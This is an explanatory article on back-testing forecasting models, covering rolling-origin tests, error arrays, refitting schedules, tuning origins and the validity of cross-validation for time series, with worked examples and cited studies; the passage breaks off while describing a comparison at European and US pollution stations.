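# Back-testing forecasts on later periods and unseen customers, and combining the errors

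## What is a back-test meant to find out?

A back-test is meant to estimate how wrong a method's forecasts will be once people start to rely on them. The analyst picks a past date, gives the method only the data that existed on that date, and compares its forecasts with what happened next.

A firm that forecasts each customer's monthly spending may have five years of records for some customers and two months for others, with new customers still arriving. This is common. Kim, McCarthy and Lee (2026), in *Forecasting Revenue with its Customer-Base Drivers*, followed 966 companies through the card transactions of about 2.3 million Americans, and the median company gained about 776 new customers a week among those cardholders alone. *Topology-based Clusterwise Regression for User Segmentation and Demand Forecasting* (2020) describes one of the world's largest cloud computing providers, which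 had millions of customer demand series to forecast but only a limited history for individual customers.

The firm would like to know next year's errors today, but it can only measure a substitute for them. Two substitutes are easy to obtain, but both tend to make a model look better than it is.

### Fit, and randomly chosen test data

One substitute is the model's fit, which is how closely it reproduces the data used to estimate it. In *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, Armstrong (2001) retells how the economist Milton Friedman learned to distrust fit in 1945. Friedman used data on turbine-blade alloys to estimate an equation that predicted how long an alloy would last under heat and stress. The equation had a high R², the share of the variation in the data that a model accounts for. Friedman used it to identify two new alloys that it predicted would survive several hundred hours, but both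 ruptured in less than four hours in the laboratory.

One reason a model can fit the past but forecast poorly is that, given enough candidate explanations, some will match past data by luck. Armstrong once used a table of random digits to make up sales figures for 31 countries and 30 candidate predictors of those sales. He let a standard selection procedure keep eight of the predictors, dropped three outlying countries and got an adjusted R² of .85. Another reason is that conditions change. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) gives structural breaks, level shifts and unexpected shocks as reasons to test a model beyond its training period.

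Fit is still some guide to how accurately a method will forecast, but a weaker one for periods further ahead. Armstrong cites a comparison by Pant and Starbuck of 13 methods on 1,001 series, in which the ranking by fit had a correlation of .49 with the ranking by accuracy one period ahead and only .2 six periods ahead.

The other easy substitute comes from machine learning, where analysts routinely set aside a random fifth or so of their observations as a test. This works when the observations are independent, but customer-months are not. If a customer's May and July fall into the training data and June into the test, the model only has to fill a gap, using July's spending, which a forecaster working in May would not have. The training data will also contain other customers' Junes, and with them the effects of any price rise or holiday rush that affected everyone.

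Cerqua, Letta and Pinto (2024), in *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data*, measured how much information from the test period inflates accuracy, using data on 3,058 US counties from 2000 to 2019. They used standard models to predict which counties would see income per head fall, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Random forests averaged 0.759 when information from the test period could reach them and 0.708 when it could not. For 2009, the year of the Great Recession, the figures were 0.692 and 0.442, so the models without that information did worse than guessing. These gaps overstate the effect of random splitting alone, because the study also counted a model as contaminated if its predictors came from the same year as the outcome. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, do accept random splits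 for models that predict a value purely from a fixed number of preceding values, as long as the errors show no leftover pattern over time.

### Some vocabulary

A series is a list of values in time order, such as one customer's monthly spending. The entity is the unit that the series describes, such as a customer, store, building or weather station. A panel is a set of series, one per entity, covering the same or overlapping periods.

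The forecast origin is the last date whose data a forecast may use, and the horizon is the number of periods past the origin that the forecast reaches. In monthly data, a forecast for March 2025 from an origin of December 2024 has a horizon of three months. The origin depends on when data arrive as well as on the calendar. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of a one-day-ahead model that needs figures for the whole of today. Nobody can run it before midnight, so staff who work from nine to five have to run it the next morning, when it becomes a same-day model.

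As the forecast origin moves forward and new data come in, the tester can either refit the model, which means estimating it again with those data, or keep the old coefficients and only feed the model the latest values. Tashman (2000), in *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, treated this as one of the choices that anyone designing such a test has to make, and complained that researchers had not analysed those choices formally, which made their studies hard to replicate. One test can use both practices. Neupane (2026), in *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City*, made weekly forecasts for 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq. During the test year, Neupane refitted the simpler statistical models every fourth week but never refitted the neural networks trained on those homes.

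A baseline is a simple reference forecast, for instance that a customer will spend in March what they spent last March. A simple forecast can still be hard to beat. Armstrong mentions a study of 98 annual series of consumer product sales in which "no change" was as accurate as any of five other methods. If a series is a random walk, meaning that each value is the last one plus unpredictable noise, any method that appears to beat "no change" does so by luck.

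Models for panels are either local or global. The analyst fits a local model to a single series, so a firm with 1,000 customers has 1,000 local models. A global model is trained on all the series together. It uses each customer's past to forecast that customer, but it applies the same function to everybody. Using one function need not restrict the forecasts. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020) proved in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* that whatever forecasts a local method produces for a set of series, some single function of the series' full histories produces them too.

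They also showed why pooling can pay. Suppose that errors lie between 0 and 1, that there are $N$ independent observations, and that the analyst picks one function from a collection $\mathcal{H}$ with $|\mathcal{H}|$ members. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$E_{out} < E_{in} + \sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{H}| + \log(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where $E_{in}$ is the average error on the training data and $E_{out}$ the expected error on new data. The square root is an allowance for how far the fit may mislead. Take 1,000 customers with 36 months each, 1,000 candidate functions and $\delta = 0.05$. One function for everybody gives an allowance of about 0.01. A separate choice for each customer means $1000^{1000}$ possible combinations, and the allowance rises to about 0.31. Monthly spending is not independent from month to month, and the bound is a worst case, so these numbers are only an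 illustration. Nor does a small allowance guarantee a small error, since one function may fit everybody equally badly.

Local and global models differ in a more practical way for a firm that keeps gaining customers. A local model needs a history of the customer it forecasts, while a global model can forecast both the customers it learned from and new ones whose data played no part in training.

### The error array

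Every forecast in a back-test has three labels: the entity $i$, the origin $o$ and the horizon $h$. Its error is the actual value minus the forecast,

$$e(i,o,h) = y(i,o+h) - \hat{y}(i,o,h)$$

so a positive error means that the customer spent more than the forecast. (Some textbooks subtract the other way round, among them the online chapter *Error measures*.) Together the errors fill a three-way array. Here is a tiny one, in dollars, for four invented customers. The analyst trained the model on A and B and kept C and D out.

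| Customer | In training? | Origin Dec 2023, horizon 1 | Origin Dec 2023, horizon 12 | Origin Dec 2024, horizon 1 | Origin Dec 2024, horizon 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | +10 | −20 | +6 | −28 |
| B | yes | −8 | +24 | −4 | +28 |
| C | no | +40 | +60 | −36 | +56 |
| D | no | −30 | −50 | +46 | −66 |
| Sum | | +12 | +14 | +12 | −10 |

Real arrays are bigger. Neupane's has 38 homes, 48 origins and 30 horizons, which makes 54,720 errors for each method.

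To get from an array to a verdict, somebody has to combine the cells. Averaging them as they stand is a poor idea, because, as The Economics Network points out, positive and negative errors cancel. The sixteen errors above average $1.75, although the typical forecast was off by far more. The usual remedy is to drop the sign or to square. The absolute error is $|e|$ and the squared error is $e^2$, and for a chosen set $S$ of cells their means are

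$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{S}|e(i,o,h)|, \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{S}e(i,o,h)^2$$

The mean absolute error of the whole table is $32. The mean squared error gives more weight to large errors. B's two errors from the later origin, −4 and +28, have a mean absolute error of 16, as two errors of 16 would, but their mean squared error is 400 instead of 256.

Both measures give big spenders more influence than small ones. A scaled error divides a method's error by the error of a simple reference forecast for the same series, which makes errors comparable between large and small customers. Hyndman and Koehler proposed a widely used version in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*.

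### Three questions a firm may ask

The formulas leave the set $S$ open, and the firm's question decides what goes into it.

Suppose the firm wants to know how well it will forecast its present customers next year, perhaps to decide whom to offer a discount. It needs the rows for known customers, A and B, at origins later than the training data, and the column that matches how far ahead it must forecast. The mean absolute error for these customers is $7 at horizon 1 and $25 at horizon 12. If the offers go out a year ahead, the relevant error is $25, not $7 or the average of the two.

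A firm deciding how much to spend on advertising instead needs to know how accurate its forecasts will be for customers it does not yet have. The relevant figure is the mean absolute error of $48 on rows C and D, because the model was fitted to the customers in rows A and B. Even that figure may be too low if the model had long purchase records for C and D, since a customer who signs up next spring will not have one. For people with no orders, the model can only forecast what an average new customer will do. *Estimating Individual Customer Lifetime Values with R* (2026), which documents a software package for such forecasts, recommends fitting the model to the most recent group of new customers, because that group is most likely to resemble the next.

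The finance department may care about neither and want only the total. The analyst then adds up the errors in each column before taking absolute values. The bottom row has a mean absolute error of $12, less than the figure for A and B alone, because the error for one customer offset the error for another. Neupane makes the same point about electricity. A city's demand averages out thousands of independent decisions, while a single home is the hardest unit to forecast. The errors would not cancel in a recession that cut everybody's spending at once.

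The table also leaves out part of the 2025 total, because someone who first buys in March 2025 has no row at the December 2024 origin. Kim and colleagues therefore built their sales forecasts from three groups: customers from before the study period, customers who joined during the training period, and customers who would join during the eleven test months. For the last group, they had to forecast both how many people would join and how much they would spend. Their model's average error for total sales was 2.65% below that of a similar model that forecast the total directly, but the difference was not statistically significant. So a firm that wants only the total may not need customer forecasts.

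An analyst has to choose between these questions before filling the array, because training on every customer leaves no rows for new ones, and averaging the errors later can't fix that. Cerqua and colleagues therefore start their guidelines with the goal. They recommend holding out later periods to forecast the same units, and whole units to predict for others. Armstrong likewise asks for tests that match the forecasting problem, and uses the 1884 tornado forecasts of J. P. Finley, a US Army sergeant, to show how a decision can affect a score. Finley was right 917 times out of 934 and predicted 11 of the 14 tornadoes. Forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 920 times but would have missed all 14 tornadoes.

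## How does a rolling-origin back-test work?

A rolling-origin back-test makes the same kind of forecast from later and later dates, as a firm would have done had it been using the method all along. The analyst goes through these steps:

1. Choose the first forecast origin, $t_0$, late enough to leave the model a reasonable amount of data to learn from.
2. Fit the model to the data up to the origin.
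3. Forecast the next $H$ periods for every series.
4. Record each error with its entity, origin and horizon.
5. Move the origin forward by $s$ periods and repeat from step 2. Stop when fewer than $H$ periods remain after the origin.

Step 5 moves test data into the training set. This is legitimate because the firm would have had those data by the new origin, but Hewamalage and colleagues point out that outsiders can hardly check code that keeps doing this for mistakes. They also warn against preparing the data once, before the test begins. If an analyst smooths a whole series, or rescales it by its overall average, the training data will contain information from later values. Such calculations belong in step 2, where the analyst has to redo them at each origin.

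With $T$ periods of data, the last usable origin is $T-H$, so the number of origins is

$$K = \left\lfloor \frac{T-H-t_0}{s} \right\rfloor + 1$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. Suppose a firm has 60 months of data, from January 2021 to December 2025. It wants six-month forecasts, places the first origin after 36 months and moves it three months at a time. Then $T=60$, $t_0=36$, $H=6$ and $s=3$, which gives $18/3+1=7$ origins.

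| Origin | Training months | Months forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 36 (Dec 2023) | 1–36 | 37–42 |
| 39 (Mar 2024) | 1–39 | 40–45 |
| 42 (Jun 2024) | 1–42 | 43–48 |
| 45 (Sep 2024) | 1–45 | 46–51 |
| 48 (Dec 2024) | 1–48 | 49–54 |
| 51 (Mar 2025) | 1–51 | 52–57 |
| 54 (Jun 2025) | 1–54 | 55–60 |

Seven origins with six forecasts each give 42 errors per customer, but these cover only 24 different months because each forecast window overlaps the next by three months. The firm forecasts months 40 to 57 twice and the other six months once. If a customer unexpectedly stops buying in August 2024, which is month 44, the forecasts from March and June will both miss it, so the 42 errors hold less information than 42 independent ones. The overlap is far greater in *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* (2026), which repeats its whole analysis on 400-day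 windows that start one day apart. Neighbouring windows share 399 days, so the paper does not count their results as independent replications.

Neupane's benchmark of household electricity forecasts follows the same scheme on a larger scale. It uses the public dataset ESHED-38, which has 1,861 daily readings for each of 38 homes. The first origin is day 1,502, the horizon is 30 days and the step is a week, so the formula gives $329/7+1=48$ origins. Neupane tested 24 configurations, each a model together with its inputs, and produced the full set of 54,720 forecasts for each one. The best configurations had errors 20 to 25% lower than those of a baseline that repeats the latest value for the same weekday.

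Neupane counted the origins back from the end of the record, so that the last forecast ended on the last day. Counting forward from $t_0$ can leave up to $s-1$ periods unused at the end, and those are the firm's most recent data. Before computing any score, Neupane's code also checked that every configuration had forecast the same homes from the same origins at the same horizons. Without such a check, a method that crashes on difficult series can score better than the others because its score leaves those series out.

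### One origin or many

In a fixed-origin test, the analyst goes through steps 1 to 4 only once. This is quick, and it suits forecasting competitions because the organisers can keep the whole test period secret until everyone has submitted their forecasts.

For a single customer, though, a fixed origin yields only one error at each horizon. Forecasting further ahead would give more errors, but it would mix different tasks. Hewamalage and colleagues note that a forecast for tomorrow depends mostly on the last few values, while trend and season may matter most for a forecast 400 days ahead. They also repeat Tashman's objection that the errors from one origin may reflect conditions particular to that period, such as the Christmas season.

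A back-test needs more than one origin, even if a firm has thousands of customers and so gets thousands of errors at each horizon from a single origin. Those errors all come from the same few months, and anything unusual about those months affects many customers at once. The measured error can therefore depend heavily on when the test begins, as Neupane's results show. For forecasts made on 24 November 2024, the scaled error over the following week, averaged over all the homes, was 0.49. For forecasts made one week later, it was 1.17, because people abruptly started heating their homes and none of the models predicted the change.

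According to Hewamalage and colleagues, Armstrong and Grohman were among the first to describe a rolling origin, in 1972. The standard reference is Tashman's 2000 review, which covered refitting, where to split the series, whether to fix or roll the origin, whether to keep the training window at a constant length, and how many test periods to use. For individual series, Tashman recommended rolling the origin, re-estimating the coefficients and using several test periods. The review also found that few forecasting programs of the day ran such tests adequately, and that general statistical packages and spreadsheet add-ins were especially likely to fall short.

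One command in the R package greybox now runs the whole loop for almost any forecasting function. The package's manual, hosted by the R Project, gives two reasons for using a rolling origin: a single outlier or a sudden shift in level can make a poor model look better than a more suitable one, and several errors per horizon show more about how a model behaves. The choice of test can also change which model ranks first, as it did in *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026), which compared models of air pollution.

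A back-test with several origins can still cover little of the record. *Wind Speed Forecasting Using a Spatio-Temporal Hybrid Model* (2026) used five origins, spread over 1,818 days of data from South African wind stations, and scored the ten days after each. Those 50 test days are fewer than 3% of the days after the first origin. The origins are 427 days (about fourteen months) apart, so the test periods fall at different times of year, but each of those times is tested on only one ten-day period. A week of unusual storms in one test period would make up a large part of the final score.

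### How much history the model gets

An early first origin leaves room for more tests, but the first few models learn from less data than the firm has today, so they will probably forecast worse than the model it is going to use. In the wind study, the first model was estimated on 80 days of data and the last on 1,447, so an average over the five origins combines errors from models with very different amounts of training data. *Greykite* (Hosseini, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which describes forecasting software its authors built at LinkedIn, recommends at least two years of training data for daily or less frequent series, so that the model can learn the yearly pattern.

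As the origin moves, the training window can either expand or slide. In the notation of *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics* (2026), if the first window runs from 0 to $w$ and the origin moves forward by $s$, an expanding window next runs from 0 to $w+s$ and a sliding window from $s$ to $w+s$. The table above uses an expanding window, which grows from 36 months to 54. A sliding window would stay at 36 months, so the last model would learn from months 19 to 54.

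An expanding window uses all the earlier data, which helps when the series is short. A sliding window drops old behaviour that may no longer apply and keeps the computing time down. It also gives the model the same amount of data at every origin, so a longer history can't be the reason if the errors shrink over the years. According to Hewamalage and colleagues, the choice makes little difference to exponential smoothing methods, which give old values very little weight. It can matter more for machine-learning models that treat an example from five years ago just like one from last month. The researchers also mention a compromise, which is to let the window expand until it is long enough and then slide it.

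Hosseini and colleagues recommend the window that best imitates how the firm will run the model. In their own tests they used expanding windows for daily and monthly data and sliding windows for hourly data, where two years already amount to more than 17,000 values. Neupane's benchmark uses both kinds. Some of its statistical models would have taken too long to fit to the full record, so each refit of those models used only the latest 730 days.

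### Step length and the calendar

A shorter step gives more origins, and costs more computing. For the firm with 60 months of data, the options look like this:

| Step | Origins | Errors per customer | Different months tested | Calendar months tested at horizon 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 19 | 114 | 24 | all twelve |
| 3 months | 7 | 42 | 24 | Jan, Apr, Jul, Oct |
| 6 months | 4 | 24 | 24 | Jan, Jul |
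| 12 months | 2 | 12 | 12 | Jan |

Shortening the step from six months to one almost quintuples the number of errors. The back-test covers the same months but forecasts each one from more distances. With a three-month step, the firm never tests a one-month-ahead forecast of December, which may be the month it cares about most. With a twelve-month step, it never tests any forecast for July to December.

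The same thing can distort a comparison between horizons. All of Neupane's origins are Sundays, and the errors peak at 5, 12, 19 and 26 days ahead, which are all Fridays. Friday is the main weekend day in Erbil, when people use more electricity and use it less regularly. Someone who saw only the error curve might think that forecasts get worse up to the fifth day and then recover. A step of eight days would have spread the weekdays over all the horizons. Hosseini and colleagues recommend a step of one period where the computing allows it, and a longer step for hourly or more frequent data. They started a new forecast every four hours for their hourly series.

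The origins should also span at least one full seasonal cycle. Hosseini and colleagues want the test periods to cover at least a year for daily or less frequent data, but they accept a month for more frequent data with a short horizon. In the electricity benchmark, an average of seven models had a scaled error of 0.41 in August and between 0.79 and 0.91 in each month from December to March, so a test confined to August would have made the forecasts look about twice as good as they are in winter. A full year still includes only one winter, which Neupane lists as a limitation of the study. The firm in the example does slightly better because its back-test includes two Decembers.

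### The horizon, and data that arrive late

The horizon depends on the decision the forecast is for, as with the discounts offered a year ahead, but a longer horizon leaves fewer origins to test. If the firm in the example needed forecasts for a full year, it would have five origins instead of seven.

Keeping the errors for different horizons separate is useful because the best method for one horizon may not be the best for another. In Neupane's benchmark, a neural network called Chronos-2 was the most accurate for the next day, with an error 25% below the baseline's. Its developers had trained it on a large, varied collection of other series, and Neupane used it without further training. Over 30 days, two averages of several models did best, but they beat Chronos-2 by only about one percentage point.

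A fair comparison between horizons requires the same origins for each. To save data on short series, the greybox manual describes including late origins whose longer forecasts extend past the end of the data. With 25 observations, eight origins starting at observation 17 give eight errors one step ahead, seven two steps ahead and six three steps ahead. If the two most recent origins were difficult to forecast from, the three-step errors may look smaller because they exclude those origins. Starting at observation 15 gives eight errors at each horizon, but leaves two fewer observations for fitting the first model. *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* uses the same origins for every horizon. In each 400-day window, these are the 373 days that have both the 14 days of history the model needs and 14 days of outcomes to check.

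When data arrive late, the back-test needs a gap between the training data and the first forecast it scores. Suppose the firm's accounts for March are complete only at the end of April. A forecast for May made at that point has March as its origin and a horizon of two months. The back-test should then skip horizon 1 and score horizons 2 to 7. In the example, the gap moves the last usable origin from month 54 to month 53, leaving six origins instead of seven.

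Some data arrive on time but change afterwards, for instance when customers return goods and the firm corrects the month's sales. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) recommends reconstructing the information that existed at each origin and reporting any excluded origins or missing outcomes. A firm that overwrites its old figures cannot reconstruct them, so its back-test will use corrected data that its forecasters did not have at the time.

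Other inputs, such as the weather on the days being forecast, do not exist yet at the origin. Neupane gave some models the recorded weather for those days to find an upper limit on how much weather information could help. Seven models ran both with and without the weather, and none forecast the first week more accurately with it. This is weak evidence about the value of weather information, because somebody seems to have filled much of the record by copying a single year. On 68% of dates, at least one temperature value recurred exactly on two or more other dates.

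### How often to refit

According to Hewamalage and colleagues, some fields refit a model at each new origin, while others only feed it the latest values, which Tashman called "updating". Standard software for exponential smoothing refits at every origin, which takes little time for one short series. People who use machine learning mostly update their models and retrain them only occasionally. For some neural networks, even updating takes some computation, because the network has to process the whole series again to rebuild its running summary.

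A model that is never refitted can become badly out of date. *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation* (2026) compared monthly refitting with a single fit to the first three quarters of the history before the test period. At the median European station, the data for the single fit ended about 637 days before the test began.

Refitting a model completely in every period may be wasteful. Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024), in *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models*, tested several updating schedules for local models on two large sets of monthly and daily series. The schedules ranged from choosing the model's form and estimating its parameters anew in every period to never changing either. Intermediate schedules, such as keeping the form but re-estimating some parameters, were as accurate as full refitting or better, or nearly so,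 and needed much less computing.

Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, asked the same question about global models in retail. Zanotti used data from two forecasting competitions, M5 and VN1, and ten kinds of model: linear regression, four methods based on decision trees and five neural networks. Two were too slow to run on the larger dataset.

| | M5 | VN1 |
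|---|---|---|
| Data | daily sales of Walmart products | weekly sales of products from 46 retailers |
| Series | 28,298 | 15,053 |
| Test period | 364 days | 52 weeks |
| Horizon | 28 days | 13 weeks |
| Step | 1 day | 1 week |
| Refit every | 7, 14, 21, 30, 60, 90, 120, 150, 180 or 364 days | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 13, 26 or 52 weeks |

The training window expanded, and the longest interval in each row means that the model was fitted only once. Zanotti compared each refitting schedule with the most frequent one, which was weekly for both datasets. On M5, refitting less often barely changed the accuracy of most models, and the differences between schedules were not statistically significant. On VN1, periodic refits were significantly more accurate than weekly ones. Even without any refitting, errors grew by less than 5%. The exception was CatBoost, one of the tree methods, whose accuracy was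 less stable.

Forecasts of a range of outcomes, which retailers need to decide how much spare stock to hold, were more sensitive to how often the model was refitted. On M5, they got up to 5 or 6% worse as refits became rarer, though refitting monthly instead of weekly made no significant difference.

Refitting monthly often cut computing time by 75%, and never refitting cut it by about 90%, although for neural networks on M5 the saving levelled off at around half. Zanotti estimated that a retailer the size of Walmart with daily data would have an average computing bill of about $750,000 with weekly refits and almost $250,000 with no refits.

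A second study by the same author, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, added 2,557 daily series from an earlier competition, M4, which come from finance, industry and other fields. Accuracy again held up when models were refitted less often. The study also measured how much the forecast for a given date changed from one origin to the next, because planners dislike forecasts that keep changing. Refitting less often generally made point forecasts steadier. The study suggests refitting about every 21 to 30 days for daily data and every eight weeks at most for weekly data.

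It also tested exponential smoothing, a local method, on M5, and accuracy fell steadily as refits became rarer. Zanotti either refitted each model completely or left it alone, whereas Spiliotis and Petropoulos also tried partial refits, so their results need not conflict, although they seem to. A local model may well need its parameters re-estimated without needing its form chosen again. Zanotti suggests that global models are more robust because they learn from many series and so depend less on the latest values of any one of them.

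These results may not carry over to every firm that forecasts its customers' spending. Zanotti attributes them partly to stable demand in the two retail datasets and warns that they may not hold where demand patterns change. The study also kept only series with at least two years of daily data or three years of weekly data, which excluded 2,192 of the 30,490 M5 series. It therefore does not show how quickly a model loses accuracy for newly launched products, and a firm whose customer base turns over quickly has a similar problem. Such a firm could run the back-test with two or three refit schedules and, if the errors don't differ, save money by refitting less often. The saving is larger for a firm that averages several models, since it must refit each one, and *The cost of ensembling* (2025) applies the same schedules to such combinations. The back-test should use the same schedule the firm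 will use in practice, because a test with weekly refits is little guide to the accuracy of a model that will run for a year without refitting.

### Separate origins for tuning

Most models have settings that the analyst must choose, such as the number of decision trees or the length of the training window. The analyst can run a back-test for each candidate setting and keep the one with the lowest error. That error is too low as an estimate of future errors, because the best result is partly due to luck, as it was with Armstrong's random predictors.

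Suppose, for example, that an analyst tries 20 settings that all have a true average error of $25. Each back-test estimate of that error is off by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of $1. On average, the best of the 20 will appear to have an error of about $23.10, so the analyst will report an improvement of almost $2 that does not exist.

So the analyst should choose the settings on earlier origins and keep the last ones for the final report. This means discarding some origins in between, because the forecast windows overlap. Suppose the firm in the example reserves 2025, months 49 to 60, for the report. The origins at months 36, 39 and 42 can be used for tuning, because their forecasts end by month 48, and those at months 48, 51 and 54 can be used for reporting. The origin at month 45 must be discarded because its forecasts run to month 51, so tuning on it would use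 data from early 2025. Three origins in each group are few. A step of one month would give seven in each group and five to discard, but the months covered would be the same.

*Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* also recommends selecting the inputs and settings in an earlier development period, then freezing them before the final rolling test. The rule applies to every choice that the results could influence, including which models to average. Neupane fixed the members of both averages before seeing any test result, and reserved the 180 days before the test year for tuning. Within those days, an automatic search tried 25 combinations of settings for LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, and scored each on 30-day forecasts made every two weeks. The best scaled error fell from 0.804 to 0.767 during the search. In the test year, LightGBM's one-week forecasts were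 still slightly less accurate than those of XGBoost, a similar method that Neupane ran with fixed settings.

If an analyst looks at the final results, changes a setting and runs the test again, the reporting origins have become tuning origins. Only data recorded after the change can cleanly replace them, so a firm with monthly data and a six-month horizon must wait half a year for even one new origin.

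## Does the way time is split change which model wins?

The way time is split often changes which model wins, mostly when the leading models are about equally accurate. Instead of a rolling origin, some analysts divide the record into training and test data at a single date, and others use cross-validation, which can use later data to predict earlier periods.

Back-testing is used both to estimate how large a model's errors will be later and to pick the most accurate of several models. A procedure can do one well and the other badly. Suppose that three models will have mean errors of $20, $22 and $24 next year. A procedure that estimates $26, $28 and $30 is $6 too high for every model but still picks the right one. A procedure that estimates $21.50, $21 and $24 is never off by more than $1.50 but picks the second model instead of the first.

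### When ordinary cross-validation is valid

In ordinary cross-validation, the analyst shuffles the observations, divides them into, say, ten equal groups, and tests a model on each group after training it on the other nine. Every observation serves once as test data, which helps when the series is short. The drawback, shared by all random splits, is that for most test months the model has also been trained on later months.

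Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, showed that the method can still be valid if the model is purely autoregressive and its errors are uncorrelated. A purely autoregressive model predicts each value only from the values before it, and uncorrelated errors mean that the error in May gives no clue to the error in June. Errors are uncorrelated, for example, when the model is flexible enough to include a better-fitting model as a special case, which the researchers consider very common in machine learning. Intuitively, once the preceding months account for everything that connects June to the rest of the series, what remains of June is new noise that training on July can't reveal.

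If the errors are correlated, the neighbouring months contain information about the month left out. Suppose a customer's monthly spending varies around $200 with a standard deviation of $20, and the correlation is 0.5 between consecutive months and 0.25 between months two apart. A simple method predicts each month as the average of the two nearest months in the training data. When the analyst leaves out only June, the method averages May and July, and the root mean squared error (the square root of the MSE) is about $15.80. A real forecaster would have to use April and May, and the error would be $20. Cross-validation therefore understates the forecasting error by about a fifth. If the months were independent, both errors would be about $24.50.

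An analyst can check for this problem with an R function that cross-validates autoregressive models and tests whether any correlation remains in the errors. If it does, the cross-validated errors may be too low and should not be used, according to the documentation reproduced by Quantargo.

Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, disputes even the favourable case. Take the version of cross-validation that leaves out one observation at a time. With $T$ observations, the expected mean squared error it reports is

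$$E[\text{CV}] = \sigma^2 + D - \frac{2}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} E(\hat{y}_i\,\varepsilon_i)$$

$\sigma^2$ is the variance of the unavoidable noise, and $D$ is the average squared distance between the model's predictions and the best possible ones. In the last term, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction for the omitted observation and $\varepsilon_i$ is that observation's noise. Cross-validation ranks models correctly on average if the last term is zero, because then only $D$ differs between them.

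The term is zero for independent data but generally not for a time series, because June's noise is part of June's value, which helps to predict July. If the analyst omits June as a target but trains on July, June's noise still influences the coefficients used to predict June, even if that noise was unpredictable from past data. The resulting bias can differ between models and so change their ranking.

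Lusompa accepts that the bias disappears as the series gets longer, and does not estimate how large it is in short ones. The note refutes the claim that uncorrelated errors are enough to remove the bias, but it does not show that cross-validation gives badly wrong results in practice. Lusompa suggests that people worried about the bias use methods that leave out whole blocks of neighbouring observations.

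Change over time is probably the bigger worry for a firm. Cross-validation draws its test months from the whole record, so it estimates the error for a typical past month, but next year may not be typical.

### How well the procedures estimate later errors

*Evaluating time series forecasting models* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič, 2019) tested eleven procedures for estimating a model's error. The researchers hid the last 30% of each series, and each procedure estimated the error from the first 70%. They then fitted the model to all of that 70% and compared the estimate with the model's actual error on the hidden part.

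They began with 1,000 artificial series from each of three random processes, with 200 values in each series. The series were stationary, meaning their average, variability and dependence on past values did not change over time. Cross-validation generally estimated the error better than a single split did, as Bergmeir and colleagues had found. But cross-validation averages over ten tests and a single split provides only one, so the comparison was uneven. A fairer comparison is with a repeated split, which draws ten origins at random, trains on a stretch of data before each one and tests on a shorter stretch after it.

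On 62 real series, including water consumption in Porto, share prices and river flows, the repeated split had the best average rank. Ordinary cross-validation came first on the 31 stationary series but was among the worst on the other 31. The cross-validation methods tended to underestimate the error, while the methods that kept the data in time order tended to overestimate it.

The researchers expanded the collection to 174 series in the 2020 version of their study. Ordinary cross-validation did worse, and *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares, 2021) reports that it was the least accurate procedure overall. The researchers recommended blocked cross-validation, in which each group is an unbroken stretch of time, for stationary series. They found the repeated split most accurate for series that change over time.

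Data from many places raise a further problem because neighbouring places resemble each other. Oliveira, Torgo and Santos Costa (2018) ran a similar comparison in *Evaluation Procedures for Forecasting with Spatio-Temporal Data*, using 96 artificial datasets and 17 real ones. The real datasets came from networks of 20 to 900 locations and covered air pollution, climate and soil. They tried splitting the data into random groups, blocks of time, blocks of neighbouring locations and combinations of these, sometimes with a buffer of unused data around the test set.

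Both cross-validation and tests on later periods gave useful estimates. Cross-validation tended to understate the error, and blocking seemed to help. Tests on later periods were sensitive to the size of the test set. This conclusion is milder than the one for the 174 single series, but the artificial data were again stationary, which favours cross-validation.

### How often they pick the best model

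Choosing between models depends much less on the procedure. Cerqueira and colleagues used ten procedures to choose among 50 models for each of 3,111 series, most of them daily series from the M4 competition. The procedures again used only the first 70% of each series, and the models forecast one step ahead.

The procedures picked the model that later proved best only 7 to 10% of the time, compared with 2% for a random choice, but the chosen model's error was typically only 0.28% to 0.58% above that of the best model. The single split had the largest gap, and the others were all within 0.07 percentage points of each other. Ordinary cross-validation estimated errors poorly, yet it was only 0.04 points behind the best procedures at choosing a model. If a procedure understates every model's error by a similar amount, the models' ranking stays the same.

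The typical loss was larger, about 1.2% to 2.25%, for the 371 series with fewer than 1,000 values. Every procedure also made some mistakes that led to much larger losses. A firm with 60 months of data per customer has far shorter series than any of these, so it should not count on typical losses this small if it chooses a model for each customer separately.

### One contest at 790 pollution stations

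If choosing the wrong model usually adds little error, many models must be nearly tied, and a small change in the test may be enough to change the winner. The paper on PM10 rankings mentioned earlier reported such a reversal at a single station in Elche, Spain. (PM10 is the mass of airborne particles up to ten micrometres across.) *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation* examined whether the same happens elsewhere, using daily readings from 2015 to 2023 at 425 European background stations (those away from traffic and industrial sites) and 365 US monitors.

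The researchers compared three models. Persistence repeats the latest value, SARIMA is a statistical model with a weekly pattern, and XGBoost combines many decision trees. Each model forecast one to seven days ahead from the first of each month in the last two years of the record. Under the static split, the researchers fitted the models once, to the first three quarters of the earlier history. Under the rolling origin, they refitted them every month to all the data up to that point.

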